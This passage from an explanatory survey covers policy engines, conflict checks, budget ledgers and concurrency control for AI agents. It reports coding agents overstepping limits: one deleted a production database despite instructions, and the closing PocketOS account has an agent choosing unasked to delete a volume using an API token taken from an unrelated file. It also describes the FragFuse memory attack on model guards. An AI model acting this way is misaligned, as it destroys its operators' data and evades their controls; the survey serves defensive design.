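This is deny-overrides with default deny. The order of the rules makes no difference, which AWS proved by automated reasoning. An administrator can therefore read a ban and know that no permission, existing or future, will override it. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, rules for agents can include conditions on a tool's parameters, so finance's ban could refer to the supplier in a `place_order` call.

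Cedar and XACML treat errors differently. Suppose the supplier's record has no tax status, so finance's rule cannot run. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, and it allows the order because the purchasing rule still matches. XACML's deny-overrides method would return an error instead, because finance's rule might have forbidden the order. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request that triggers an error, but they worried that one faulty new rule could stop a working application. Cedar does report the error with its decision, so the company's enforcement point can refuse the order if it is programmed to check for errors.

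XACML rules can also carry obligations. Suppose the maintenance rule requires a message to finance and the purchasing rule requires nothing. Under permit-overrides, the software can stop at the first permission it finds. If it reaches the purchasing rule first, it allows the compressor and never returns the obligation to tell finance. OASIS warns that the set of obligations is therefore not deterministic, and offers ordered versions of the methods that always process rules in the order listed. The maintenance rule then has to be listed before the purchasing rule.

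### The precedence order in the Unified Policy Architecture

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, combine several methods. Their design can allow a request, deny it, or hold it until a person approves. It gathers every matching rule and compares them in this order:

1. **Priority.** The rule with the higher priority value wins.
2. **Effect.** Among rules of equal priority, Deny beats Approve, and Approve beats Allow.
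3. **Specificity.** If several rules remain, the most specific one wins.
4. **Version.** The policy version settles any remaining tie.

With the priorities in the table of rules, UPA allows the compressor order. If all three rules had the same priority, UPA would refuse it. The company could also change the maintenance rule's effect from Allow to Approve, so that a manager would review each emergency order before it went out.

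UPA compares rules' effects before their specificity, so any rules that reach this third step already have the same effect. Specificity might still determine which manager has to approve an order, but a narrow exception can override a broad ban only if it has a higher priority value.

The paper is also inconsistent about priority. When Raghav and colleagues later describe the language for writing UPA's rules, they give only the order Deny, Approve, Allow, and say that a request matching both an Allow and a Deny rule is denied. Under that version, the maintenance exception could never work, whatever its priority. Anyone who builds UPA would have to choose one of the two versions before writing exceptions.

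### AgenticRei

AgenticRei, the system that Joshi and colleagues propose, has no priority numbers. Its policies instead state which of two named rules prevails. The system builds on an older policy language called Rei and uses five kinds of statement:

| Statement | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Allows an action | An agent may install software on a managed computer |
| Prohibition | Forbids an action | No agent may export a regulated dataset |
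| Obligation | Attaches a duty to a permitted action | The agent must tell the head of security about the installation |
| Dispensation | Waives an obligation | The agent need not report a payment to an exempt customer |
| Rule priority | Names two rules and states which prevails | The permission for approved exports prevails over the export ban |

When an agent calls a tool or messages another agent, software outside the model reduces the request to the actor, the action and the resource affected. The software discards credentials from issuers not trusted under the policy. A logic engine then looks for matching rules and returns permit, prohibit or default deny, along with any obligations. A timeout or internal error also results in default deny. The system logs the rule that determined the result and the policy version in force.

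The data-export example has three statements:

1. No agent may export a regulated dataset.
2. An agent may export a regulated dataset if it has a credential from the compliance authority, which the policy identifies by name.
3. Statement 2 prevails over statement 1.

A request from an agent without a credential matches only the ban, so AgenticRei refuses it. AgenticRei also refuses a request from an agent with a credential from another issuer, because the software has already discarded that credential. If the agent has a credential from the named authority, its request matches both the ban and the permission. The third statement settles this conflict in favour of the permission, so AgenticRei allows the export.

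In a payments example, the policy forbids an agent from making high-value payments on its own, but approval from the treasury authority activates a permission that overrides the ban. The permission carries an obligation to file a report within 15 days with FinCEN, the US agency that collects such reports. If the other party to the payment belongs to an exempt class, a dispensation waives the report but not the treasury's approval.

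In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds from start to finish. The engine's query took less than one millisecond, and most of the rest was communication between programs. The prototype matches the issuer's name but does not yet verify signatures, so a finished system would have to do more work on each request.

AgenticRei reliably issues obligations, but it cannot guarantee that agents fulfil them. It records each obligation and its deadline, adds the obligation to the tool's result for the agent to read, and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline. By then the agent has already installed the software or made the payment.

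The software-installation example also shows how easily a policy author can require an agent to do something it isn't permitted to do. The policy, as Joshi and colleagues print it, permits the installation and requires a notification, but doesn't permit the agent to send one. Under default deny, the agent would apparently need another policy that allows it to send the notification.

### Could an ordinary policy engine do the same?

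Joshi and colleagues argue that obligations, explicit priority rules, reasoning over categories and policy-based trust in issuers are "structurally inexpressible" in engines that only allow or deny. They also concede that some of these have workarounds, which achieve more than "structurally inexpressible" suggests.

The export example needs only two rules in Cedar:

- Permit the export of a regulated dataset when the compliance authority issued the agent's credential.
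- Forbid the export of a regulated dataset unless the compliance authority issued the agent's credential.

These give the same answers for all three agents, provided that other software has verified the credential. Cedar's documentation contains a rule of the same form, which forbids people from viewing private photos unless they own them. Because the exception sits inside the ban, whoever maintains the ban has to edit it for every new exception, and after 20 exceptions it may be hard to read. In AgenticRei, the ban stays unchanged, and each exception has its own permission and priority statement that an auditor can find.

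| Feature of AgenticRei | Workaround | What the workaround lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule priority | An "unless" clause in the ban, or a custom combining method in XACML | A separate record of which rule prevails |
| Obligation | An XACML obligation, or a rule that checks whether the agent has already logged or reported something | Tracking of deadlines |
| Dispensation | An "unless" clause in the duty | A separate record of the waiver |
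| A ban on a whole category of data | A list or group of data types | Automatic coverage of subcategories |

The claim is weakest for XACML. The paper's abstract groups it with engines that handle only permissions and prohibitions, but XACML has had obligations for years. OASIS requires an enforcement point to deny access unless it understands and can discharge every obligation attached to the decision. This is stronger than AgenticRei's approach for duties that software can perform at once, such as writing a log entry, because the action cannot go ahead without them. AgenticRei is better at handling a duty such as a report due in 15 days. Later in the paper, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge XACML's obligations and fairly object that the standard does not track them over time.

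The difference between AgenticRei and a plain list is smaller for rules about categories of data. AgenticRei can forbid agents to read protected health information, and the ban automatically covers genetic test results if the company's data model lists them as a kind of health information. With a plain list, somebody has to add each new type of record to the rule. But somebody also has to classify each new type correctly in the data model, or AgenticRei's ban will miss it too.

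So ordinary engines can reproduce most of AgenticRei's allow-or-deny answers. AgenticRei's advantages are in maintenance and auditing, which could matter a lot to a company with hundreds of rules, but the paper supports them with worked examples and does not measure them. Writing its more expressive policies also takes people who understand both governance and formal logic, which Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem.

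A priority statement settles a conflict only between the two rules it names, so somebody has to notice the conflict before writing the statement. Several statements can form a cycle in which every rule is overridden by another. AgenticRei does not yet check a policy for conflicts before deployment.

### Finding contradictions before deployment

The basic check is simple. Take each pair of rules with opposite answers and ask whether any possible request satisfies both. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, state it formally. A rule r has a decision d_r, and its scope is the set of requests that meet its conditions. Rules r and r′ conflict if

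**d_r ≠ d_r′ and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅**

A policy with 30 rules that allow and 10 that forbid has 300 pairs to check. Testing every possible request against each pair would take far too long, but the form of VEPA's rules makes this unnecessary. Each request is a record with fixed fields, and each field has a fixed list of possible values. A rule specifies which values it matches in each field. Two rules therefore overlap exactly when every field has at least one value that both match.

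Here is the check for the purchasing rule and finance's ban, with amounts sorted into bands:

| Field | Purchasing rule accepts | Finance's ban accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Place order | Place order | Place order |
| Amount | Up to $6,000 | Any | Up to $6,000 |
| Supplier's tax status | Any | Lapsed | Lapsed |

The last column has no empty cells, so the rules conflict. The cells in that column describe requests that trigger the conflict, such as a $2,000 order from a supplier with lapsed documents. If an administrator changes the purchasing rule to accept every tax status except "lapsed", the bottom right cell becomes empty and the conflict disappears.

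VEPA records a missing fact as "unknown", which counts as different from "lapsed". The corrected purchasing rule would therefore accept a supplier with no tax record unless the administrator also excludes "unknown".

The check also flags exceptions that the company wants, such as the maintenance rule. VEPA permits no overlap, so finance's ban would have to exclude emergency repairs explicitly, much as it would in Cedar. A company that prefers priority statements could instead use the check to list every pair of overlapping rules that still lacks one.

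### VEPA's method and results

VEPA uses the check inside a system that revises its own rules:

1. A language model converts each of the agent's actions into a record with the fixed fields.
2. The active rules allow or refuse the action. If none applies, VEPA gives no answer, and a fallback has to decide.
3. After each batch of actions, VEPA receives feedback on what the right decisions were.
4. A language model proposes changes to the rules.
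5. Ordinary software rejects any proposal that contains invalid or conflicting rules. For a conflict, it gives the model an example of a request on which the rules clash.
6. VEPA picks the version that best balances correcting past mistakes with preserving past successes.
7. A new rule takes effect only when enough evidence supports it. With no counterexamples it needs at least 13 supporting cases, with one it needs about 32, and with two about 51.

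Nguyen and colleagues tested this on recorded agent behaviour from three safety and security benchmarks. They compared VEPA with AGrail and LiSA, which store what they learn as ordinary text that a language model interprets. They scored each system by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrongly allowed and wrongly refused actions.

| Test on the three benchmarks combined | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
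|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at the end | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| F1 with 10% of the feedback reversed | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Earlier correct decisions that later became wrong | 3.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% |

The F1 scores in the table cover only actions that VEPA's active rules could decide. By the end of separate tests on each benchmark, the rules covered 80% to 89% of actions. VEPA also scored highest when the researchers counted every action and let a language model decide those the rules didn't cover.

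Removing the software that checks proposals lowered F1 by 0.13, more than removing any other component. This suggests the checks matter, but it does not show how much harm contradictions do, because the software also rejects invalid rules.

VEPA guarantees that no two active rules will give opposite answers to the same record, as long as the list of fields stays fixed. This guarantee applies only after the language model has filled in the record. If the model reads lapsed tax documents as valid, the rules will give a consistent but wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might cause such an error deliberately. If the record has no field for tax status, VEPA cannot express finance's ban. VEPA's rules also only allow or refuse actions, so the check cannot detect when an agent has a duty it lacks permission to perform.

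Freedom from conflict is also a fairly weak property. Deleting finance's ban would remove its conflicts with the other rules as effectively as correcting them would. VEPA's comparison with past decisions gives some protection against such a deletion, but only if the feedback includes orders the ban should have stopped.

### Asking a language model, or taking a vote

A company could instead show both rules to a language model and ask which should prevail. The model could consider what each rule is for, and it might handle an emergency that nobody foresaw when writing the policy. Baracaldo accepts that some rules need this kind of judgment. For example, no exact test exists for whether an agent is flattering a user, so a model has to enforce a rule against it.

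Baracaldo objects to relying on prompt instructions to enforce rules that software can check exactly, and calls the practice "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Many systems that use written policies resolve conflicts by choosing the rule whose text most resembles the request, but resemblance is a poor guide to which rule has authority. A supplier could fill a product description with the words "urgent" and "repair" to make an ordinary order appear to match the maintenance exception.

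Joshi and colleagues object mainly that a model may give different answers to the same request, which makes it hard to establish later why the system allowed a disputed payment. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody can directly check whether two rules written in ordinary language conflict until a model applies them. Attackers can also exploit the model. Baracaldo describes FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless content in an agent's memory. It defeated all three model-based guards that its developers tested, including AGrail.

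Voting among several models reduces random mistakes. If each of three models errs independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

**3p²(1 − p) + p³**

If three agents each err 5% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But three copies of one model reading the same misleading product description are unlikely to err independently. If they always make the same mistake, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time.

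Following the majority of the rules would be worse. Two rules allow the compressor order and one forbids it, so the order would go ahead. Purchasing could then override any ban from finance by writing the same permission twice.

Decisions can still be unpredictable when the method for combining rules is fixed. UPA can use a language model to score how likely a request is to be an attack, and one of its example rules refuses requests that score 0.80 or higher. Raghav and colleagues therefore promise the same decision only when such scores are also the same. A request that scores close to 0.80 could be allowed one day and refused the next, under the same rules and order of precedence.

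## Keeping permitted actions from colliding

A policy with no contradictory rules can still let a company overspend, as happened when the approval agent approved two $6,000 orders against one $10,000 budget.

### Two orders from one budget

The same thing can happen between two agents. Suppose the company adds a second purchasing agent with the same role, and each agent reads the balance separately before ordering.

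| Step | First agent | Second agent | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the balance: $10,000 | | $10,000 |
| 2 | | Reads the balance: $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | Places a $6,000 order | | $4,000 |
| 4 | | Places a $6,000 order | −$2,000 |

The company has again spent $12,000. The problem is the gap between reading the balance and placing the order. In ordinary software this gap may last milliseconds, but a language model can take minutes to decide what to order, which gives other agents much more time to interfere.

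Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, uses the same example, a budget of 10 and two spends of 6, to prove that agents which each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared limit. Showing the agents the current total doesn't reliably prevent overspending. Heng tested this on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, in which a planner, an executor and a verifier shared an allowance of 20 commands. The team exceeded the allowance in all five ordinary runs, and in four out of five when it could see the live count. It never did so when the software refused the 21st command, or when the software divided the allowance among the agents beforehand. Five runs per condition is very few, but software that refuses the 21st command will block it in every run.

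### Reserving the money in one step

The purchasing agents need a ledger that checks the balance and sets the money aside in a single indivisible, or atomic, step. No other request can run between the check and the reservation. With a budget B, the ledger accepts a request to reserve an amount x only if

**reserved + spent + x ≤ B**

and in the same step adds x to the reserved total. The first agent's request passes, because 0 + 0 + 6,000 is less than 10,000. The second agent's request fails, because 6,000 + 0 + 6,000 is 12,000. That agent can look for something costing up to $4,000 or ask for more money. When the first order goes through, the ledger moves its $6,000 from "reserved" to "spent".

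Wei and Xiong include such a ledger in AGAC and prove that spending on a task never exceeds its budget, B, however many agents share that budget. The total of reserved and spent money starts at zero. Reservations can't raise it above B, and completing an order moves money from reserved to spent without changing the total. Since spent money is part of this total, it can't exceed B.

The proof depends on several conditions:

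- The ledger is available. If an enforcement point cannot reach it, it has to refuse the order.
- A repeated request counts once. Suppose the payments agent sends a payment, gets no reply and tries again. Both attempts carry the same idempotency key, a label for that one payment, so the bank can recognise the repeat and pay once.
- Somebody can find out what happened to a request that got no reply. Until then, the ledger treats the money as spent.
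- Services report their charges honestly.

The result also covers only one task's budget, so anyone who splits a job into n tasks, each with a budget of B, can spend nB. To prevent this, Wei and Xiong add a ledger of the principal's total spending across tasks.

Tests readily expose the danger of checking without reserving. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) had several agents draw on one budget for model usage. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock on the budget during the check, and in none of the 30 runs with a properly locked counter. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning budgets from the public bug trackers of 21 agent projects. The problem therefore recurs in independently built software, but the reports don't measure how common it is, because Khan searched for overruns.

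Dividing the budget in advance removes the need to consult a shared ledger for every order, but it reduces flexibility. If each purchasing agent received $5,000, neither could place a $6,000 order, even with all $10,000 unspent. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that deducts the second agent's allowance from the first's when one agent hands work to another. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning a negative allowance to another agent.

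Divided budgets can also fail when messages are lost. If a payment completes after the agent has given up on it, the agent may spend the same allowance again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore reserves the money before the request is sent, and ties each reservation to one operation, one recipient, a maximum charge and an idempotency key.

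### A repair and a copy that missed each other

A ledger works because the company knows in advance that the budget is shared and can express the limit as a number. But many collisions involve facts that nobody thought to protect. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of servers. Each program has a deployment, which specifies the packaged version, or image, to run.

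A faulty update had left three deployments on a bad image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected deployment, while Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for one of them, `geo`. A canary is a copy that later receives a small share of real traffic, so that engineers can test a release before everyone gets it.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update is in place, and A then lists the deployments | A plans to repair three deployments |
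| 4.5 s | B reads which image `geo` uses | B has the name of the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates `geo-canary` with that image | The canary is faulty and missing from A's list |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments on its list | `geo` is correct, but its canary is not |

Both agents reported success. The canary had no running copies yet, so it triggered no alarm, and the fault would have appeared only when real users reached the canary.

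Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found four faulty deployments instead of three. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would have done no better, which seems a little overstated. A's final check listed the new canary, but A decided it was outside the incident, and a more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image. Still, B had no reason to suspect anything, so relying on agents to notice such things is a poor plan.

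### Why separate things to write are not enough

A common precaution is to have each agent change different things. Some coding tools, for example, tell their agents to edit separate sets of files. The two Kubernetes agents already met this condition, because A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one.

The missing condition concerns what they read. Let R be the set of things an agent reads and W the set it writes. Heng gives the standard test from parallel computing, under which A and B can safely work at the same time if

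**W_A ∩ W_B = ∅, W_A ∩ R_B = ∅ and W_B ∩ R_A = ∅**

Neither agent may write anything that the other reads or writes. Giving the agents separate writing tasks stops them from writing to the same thing, but one can still change something the other has read. In the Kubernetes case, A changed `geo`'s image, which B had read, and B changed the list of deployments, which A had read.

Separating the reading as well would be difficult because nobody can say beforehand what R will contain. Agents search whole code repositories and list everything on a cluster before they settle on a plan. Keeping agents away from each other's data would also stop many of them from doing their jobs, including the two purchasing agents, which both need to know the balance.

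### Serializability

The usual standard for correct concurrent work is serializability, meaning the work ends as if the agents had run one after another in some order. For agents, Lyu and colleagues require that everything an agent reads match what it would have seen at its place in that order, and that the final state be the one that order would have produced.

One way to test whether a run is serializable is to work out which agent would have had to go first. B read `geo`'s image before A replaced it, so B must come before A. But A listed the deployments before B added the canary, so A must come before B. No order satisfies both, so the run is not serializable. More generally, a run is serializable if arrows drawn from each agent to every agent that must follow it form no loop.

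The two $6,000 orders also fail the test, because whichever agent went second would have read a balance of $4,000. Serializability doesn't determine which agent should get the money, and it can't prevent failures that would have happened even with one agent working alone.

### Four ways to coordinate agents

Running one agent at a time guarantees a serial result but gives up the speed of running several at once. Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case, at a slower pace than in the run shown in the table, to compare methods that let agents overlap. The two agents took 50.2 seconds one after the other and 31.8 seconds together without coordination, but the uncoordinated run again left the canary on the bad image.

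With two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it writes, and it keeps its locks until it finishes. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same thing, but an exclusive lock can't coexist with another agent's lock. In the replay, B could not create the canary because A had locked the list of deployments for reading, and A could not repair `geo` because B had locked it for reading. After about 16 seconds they were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The system stopped B and undid its progress, and B started again after A finished. The result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, longer than running the agents in turn.

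With optimistic retry, agents work without locks, and the system checks for conflicts at the end. The system records what each agent read. If another agent has since changed any of that data, the system discards the work and the agent starts over. In the replay, A finished first and B failed the check, so about 32 seconds of work was discarded and the whole run took 63.7 seconds. Heng points out that the record has to include everything that influenced the agent, such as a price it read five turns before placing an order. If the system checked only what the last tool call touches, it would miss that the price was outdated.

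Standard optimistic retry also keeps an agent's changes in a private buffer until they pass the check. This works for database rows, but an agent debugging a live cluster has to apply a change to the cluster to see its effect.

A popular approach for code is to have each agent edit its own copy of the project and then combine the copies with a tool such as Git. Git detects when two agents have changed the same lines, but many conflicts don't involve the same lines. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes code calling a function named `f_A` while another agent renames that function to `func_A`. The edits are in different files and merge cleanly, but the program no longer works.

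Running the program's tests after each merge should catch many of these failures. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system called CAID, which scored 63.3% when agents had separate copies and checks at the merge, compared with 55.5% in a shared workspace and 57.2% with a single agent. Merging can be a good choice for code, but it doesn't help with things that cannot be copied, such as a live cluster or a bank balance.

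### How CoAgent notifies agents and undoes writes

CoAgent relies on something that ordinary database software lacks. A language model can judge whether a change affects its plan, and it can repair part of its work instead of starting again. The system works as follows:

1. It gives each agent a place in an order before the work starts.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and writes, and most tools that write also come with a way to undo the change. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy.
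3. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the changes made so far by agents earlier in the order and hides those made by later ones.
4. If an earlier agent then changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected steps.
5. If two writes to the same thing happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later agent's write, makes the earlier agent's write and then reapplies the one it undid. It skips this when the later write would simply replace the earlier one.

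In the replay, A came before B. When A repaired `geo` after 15.7 seconds, CoAgent notified B of the new image. B found that only the canary's image depended on the old one and replaced the canary's image with a single command, 6.4 seconds after A's change. The run ended correctly and took 32.8 seconds, only one second longer than with no coordination.

The fixed order prevents agents from triggering each other's updates forever. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. If each is notified of the other's changes, every update triggers another. CoAgent notifies only later agents of earlier agents' changes, so the earlier agent sets its number once, the later agent adjusts once, and both stop.

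CoAgent holds back actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, until every agent earlier in the order has finished. The company's payments agent would therefore often have to wait its turn, much as it would without CoAgent. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that takes a similar precaution. It groups tool calls into transactions and releases irreversible effects only when the transaction settles.

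CoAgent's guarantee of serializability depends on accurate declarations and on correct judgments by the agents it notifies. Declarations are a problem for agents that normally type commands into a terminal, since a command can read or change almost anything. The researchers had another agent, which could inspect the system but not change it, write tools for the working agent. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster repair tasks, and the working agent solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent using plain commands. These tasks did not test collisions, so much of the improvement probably came from the tools showing the agent where to look. If a declaration were wrong, CoAgent would fail to detect a conflict, a weakness it shares with effect contracts.

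### Results on ten contended workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster repair tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a second task to conflict with each. They ran every pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model. A trial counted as correct if its outcome matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Correct trials | Speed compared with serial | Deadlocks or aborts per trial | Tokens compared with serial |
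|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | Reference | 1× | None | 1× |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5× | None | About 1× |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than 13% | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks | Substantially more |
| Optimistic retry | Far more than 13% | 0.93× | 0.95 aborts | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | About 5% below serial | 1.4× | None | 1.15× |

Locking saved almost no time because agents read so much at the start that they soon blocked each other. Optimistic retry was slower than running the agents one at a time and cost nearly twice as much. Users usually pay by the token, the unit of text that a model processes.

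The researchers built every pair of tasks to collide, so the 13% success rate without coordination shows how rarely agents avoid collisions by themselves on such tasks. It does not measure how often ordinary multi-agent work succeeds.

CoAgent's remaining errors came from the model. In five of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notification was relevant. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often. A 5% error rate may be tolerable for a canary that engineers will inspect before release, but it is too high for a spending limit, which a ledger can enforce exactly.

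### No control, locking and snapshot isolation in 900 sessions

Another study suggests that preventing collisions can add much less overhead. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, ran 900 sessions with the older GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of three workflows and three kinds of control. Under snapshot isolation, an agent works from the data as it stood when the agent started, and the system rejects the agent's change if another agent has since altered something the first agent read.

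The results show how often an agent relied on a value that another agent later changed:

| Control | Editor and reviewer | Planner, then executor | Three-agent ticket handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Without control, the conflict rates depended largely on the workflows. The editor and the reviewer always conflicted because both had to read a document before either changed it. The planner and the executor never conflicted because the planner finished before the executor started. A newer model would probably produce similar rates in these two workflows, although its costs could differ.

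Snapshot isolation missed 3% of sessions in the ticket workflow because Khan's version checked only agents that tried to write. In those sessions, one agent read an early version of a ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing to the shared data. The ticket then changed, but the system had no write to reject. A stricter version that also checks agents that only read would close this gap.

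Khan found no detectable effect of snapshot isolation on cost when comparing whole groups of sessions, but a more sensitive comparison of matched sessions showed that it used about 8% more tokens in one workflow. Locking made ticket handling 62% more expensive. When Khan repeated the 900 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, locking made ticket handling 124% more expensive, and snapshot isolation again added no detectable cost.

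These figures look much better than the 1.83× that Lyu and colleagues measured for optimistic retry, which also checks for conflicts at the end. The difference is partly due to how much work a conflict destroys. In a further test by Khan, each rejected change required roughly one extra model response, whereas in the CoAgent tests an agent had to repeat its whole task. Khan's table also doesn't measure whether the agents completed their tasks. With the editor and reviewer, both controls reached 0% by rejecting the reviewer's change in every session, which prevented a stale review but left the company without any review.

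Khan also looked for collisions in workflows not designed to cause them. Among 600 sessions based on six published templates, 90 contained a stale read, all in the one template where agents shared an editable workspace. Khan found none in 600 recorded runs from a public collection. A stale read does not always change an agent's conclusion. When Khan gave agents the current value instead, the reviewer changed its conclusion in all 43 cases, an engineer agent in 18 of 33, and the editor in none of 100. A company whose agents rarely edit the same data may need little more than a budget ledger.

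### How much to lock, and for how long

Yang and colleagues, who presented their position paper at a machine learning conference in 2026, argue that developers often mistake collisions for poor communication between agents. They set out the choices that a developer has to make, of which two matter most for locks:

| Choice | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| What one lock covers | A single function in a file. More agents can work at once, but the system has more locks to track. | The whole file. This is simpler, but agents may wait although their work does not overlap. |
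| How long a transaction lasts | A single tool call. Conflicts are brief, but coordination takes more effort overall. | A whole subtask. Coordination happens less often, but conflicts are likelier and undoing the work costs more. |

If the purchasing agents locked individual supplier records, one agent could update a supplier's delivery terms while the other updated a different supplier. Locking the whole database would make one of them wait. But every order affects the same budget total, so using separate locks for the budget would require splitting the money into separate budgets.

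A transaction can also be too short. If reading the balance is one transaction and placing the order is another, both agents can still read $10,000 and overspend. But if one transaction covers an agent's entire decision, the other agents have to wait while it decides. A reservation avoids both problems by checking the balance and deducting the money in one quick call. The agent can deliberate before that call without blocking the others, and it finds out immediately if the money is gone.

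Developers must also decide whether agents or software should mark where each transaction begins and ends. Agents can fit each transaction to the work, but a model that misunderstands how transactions work may leave a vital step outside the transaction. Software may split steps that belong together or combine steps that don't.

Yang and colleagues disagree with developers who expect capable models to settle conflicts by talking to each other. They argue that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the models are, and that negotiation uses up time and tokens. They offer no new experiment to support this, and the rate of conflict depends heavily on how much the agents share. Their stronger argument is that nobody can easily audit a rule that exists only in a model's behaviour.

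### Acting on contradictory claims

Locks and version checks protect data, but agents also act on what other agents tell them. For example, an agent that looked at old data might report that a new release is working while the current monitoring screen shows failures. The agent that receives this report has to check it and reverse the release.

Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHarness*, built 600 tasks of this kind and tested 15 models on them. Each task includes messages from other agents, files and screenshots. The instructions say that the claims conflict but not which one is true. To pass, an agent has to meet every requirement, including steps such as releasing a lock or handing the work on. These are some of the scores with the models' reasoning effort set to high:

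| Model | Tasks passed | Average share of checks met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.5% | 63.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.8% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 25.9% |

The best models did most of the work correctly but rarely finished all of it. Weaker models tended to rely on the misleading message, while stronger ones used the screenshots. More reasoning helped little, and it hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash, which passed 13.5% of tasks at low effort. The step limit also mattered for some models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed 12.8% of tasks with 20 steps and 29.2% with 40.

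Agents had more trouble fixing a conflict than investigating it. They passed 28.1% of tasks that required only an investigation and 11.0% of those that also required a fix. In a control group of scenarios, pass rates at the same points in the sequence barely differed. The evidence for this gap is borderline (p = 0.052), and the gap in the share of checks met was smaller and not statistically significant.

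Even the best models failed more than 58% of the actions that close a task, often because they did not release a lock or hand over the work. An unreleased lock can block every other agent that needs the same data, so the software should release locks when a task ends or after a fixed time, instead of relying on agents to do it.

A blocked agent might also try to remove whatever is blocking it. *ClashBench* (2026) provides 268 test cases in which an agent's task needs a resource, such as a lock or a network port, that another task is already using. Permission rules can help by forbidding agents to release each other's locks or stop each other's work.

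## What happens when the rules are incomplete

An enforcement point can only apply the rules it has, and an agent that decides for itself how to achieve a goal may well attempt an action that the rule writers never considered.

### Four kinds of gap

Rules can fall short of what a company wants in at least four ways:

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| No rule covers the case | A supplier adds a tool for opening a credit account, and the company's policy doesn't mention credit |
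| A permission is wider than its owner intended | Finance lets the purchasing agent amend open orders so that it can change delivery dates, but the same permission lets it double the quantity |
| A restriction disappears in translation | The company allows payments only to a supplier's account on file, but the bank's tokens have no way to specify a recipient |
| A rule is out of date | The purchasing agent may send deliveries only to the Mill Road warehouse, and the company has moved out |

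The warehouse rule now fails in both directions. It allows deliveries to an empty building and forbids deliveries to the new one.

### Default allow and default deny

The default determines what happens to a request that no rule matches. If no rule covers credit, default allow lets a purchasing agent open a credit account, while default deny makes it wait until somebody writes a rule about credit. VEPA instead leaves the decision to other software.

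In the other three examples a rule matches the request, so changing the default has no effect. An agent with permission to amend orders can still double a quantity under default deny. Default deny may also encourage permissions that are too broad, because every blocked task gives somebody a reason to complain, and granting one broad permission ends the complaints sooner than granting ten narrow ones.

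Two of the tests already described suggest how much useful work default deny can block. Noyan's task-limited agents lacked a permission they needed in 23% of tasks. Muruaga's gateway lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval, and 5.3 of those points were lost only because nobody was there to approve the work.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on what the uncovered requests might do. Let p be the share of them that would cause harm, H the average cost of a harmful one and V the average value of a harmless one. Refusing them all is better than allowing them all if

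**pH > (1 − p)V**

Suppose one in 200 requests that no rule covers is harmful, and a harmless one is worth $20. The expected benefit of allowing a request is then $19.90. If the requests are payments and a harmful one costs $6,000, the expected loss is $30 per request, so the company should refuse them. If they are look-ups of delivery times and a harmful one costs $50, the expected loss is 25 cents, so refusing them would be wasteful.

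A company can therefore use different defaults for different kinds of action. But p is hard to estimate, and it rises once an attacker starts looking for cases the rules don't cover. Someone also has to know what an unfamiliar tool does before assigning it to a category, which is a good reason to refuse tools that nobody has examined.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published this account the next day:

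1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a credential and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
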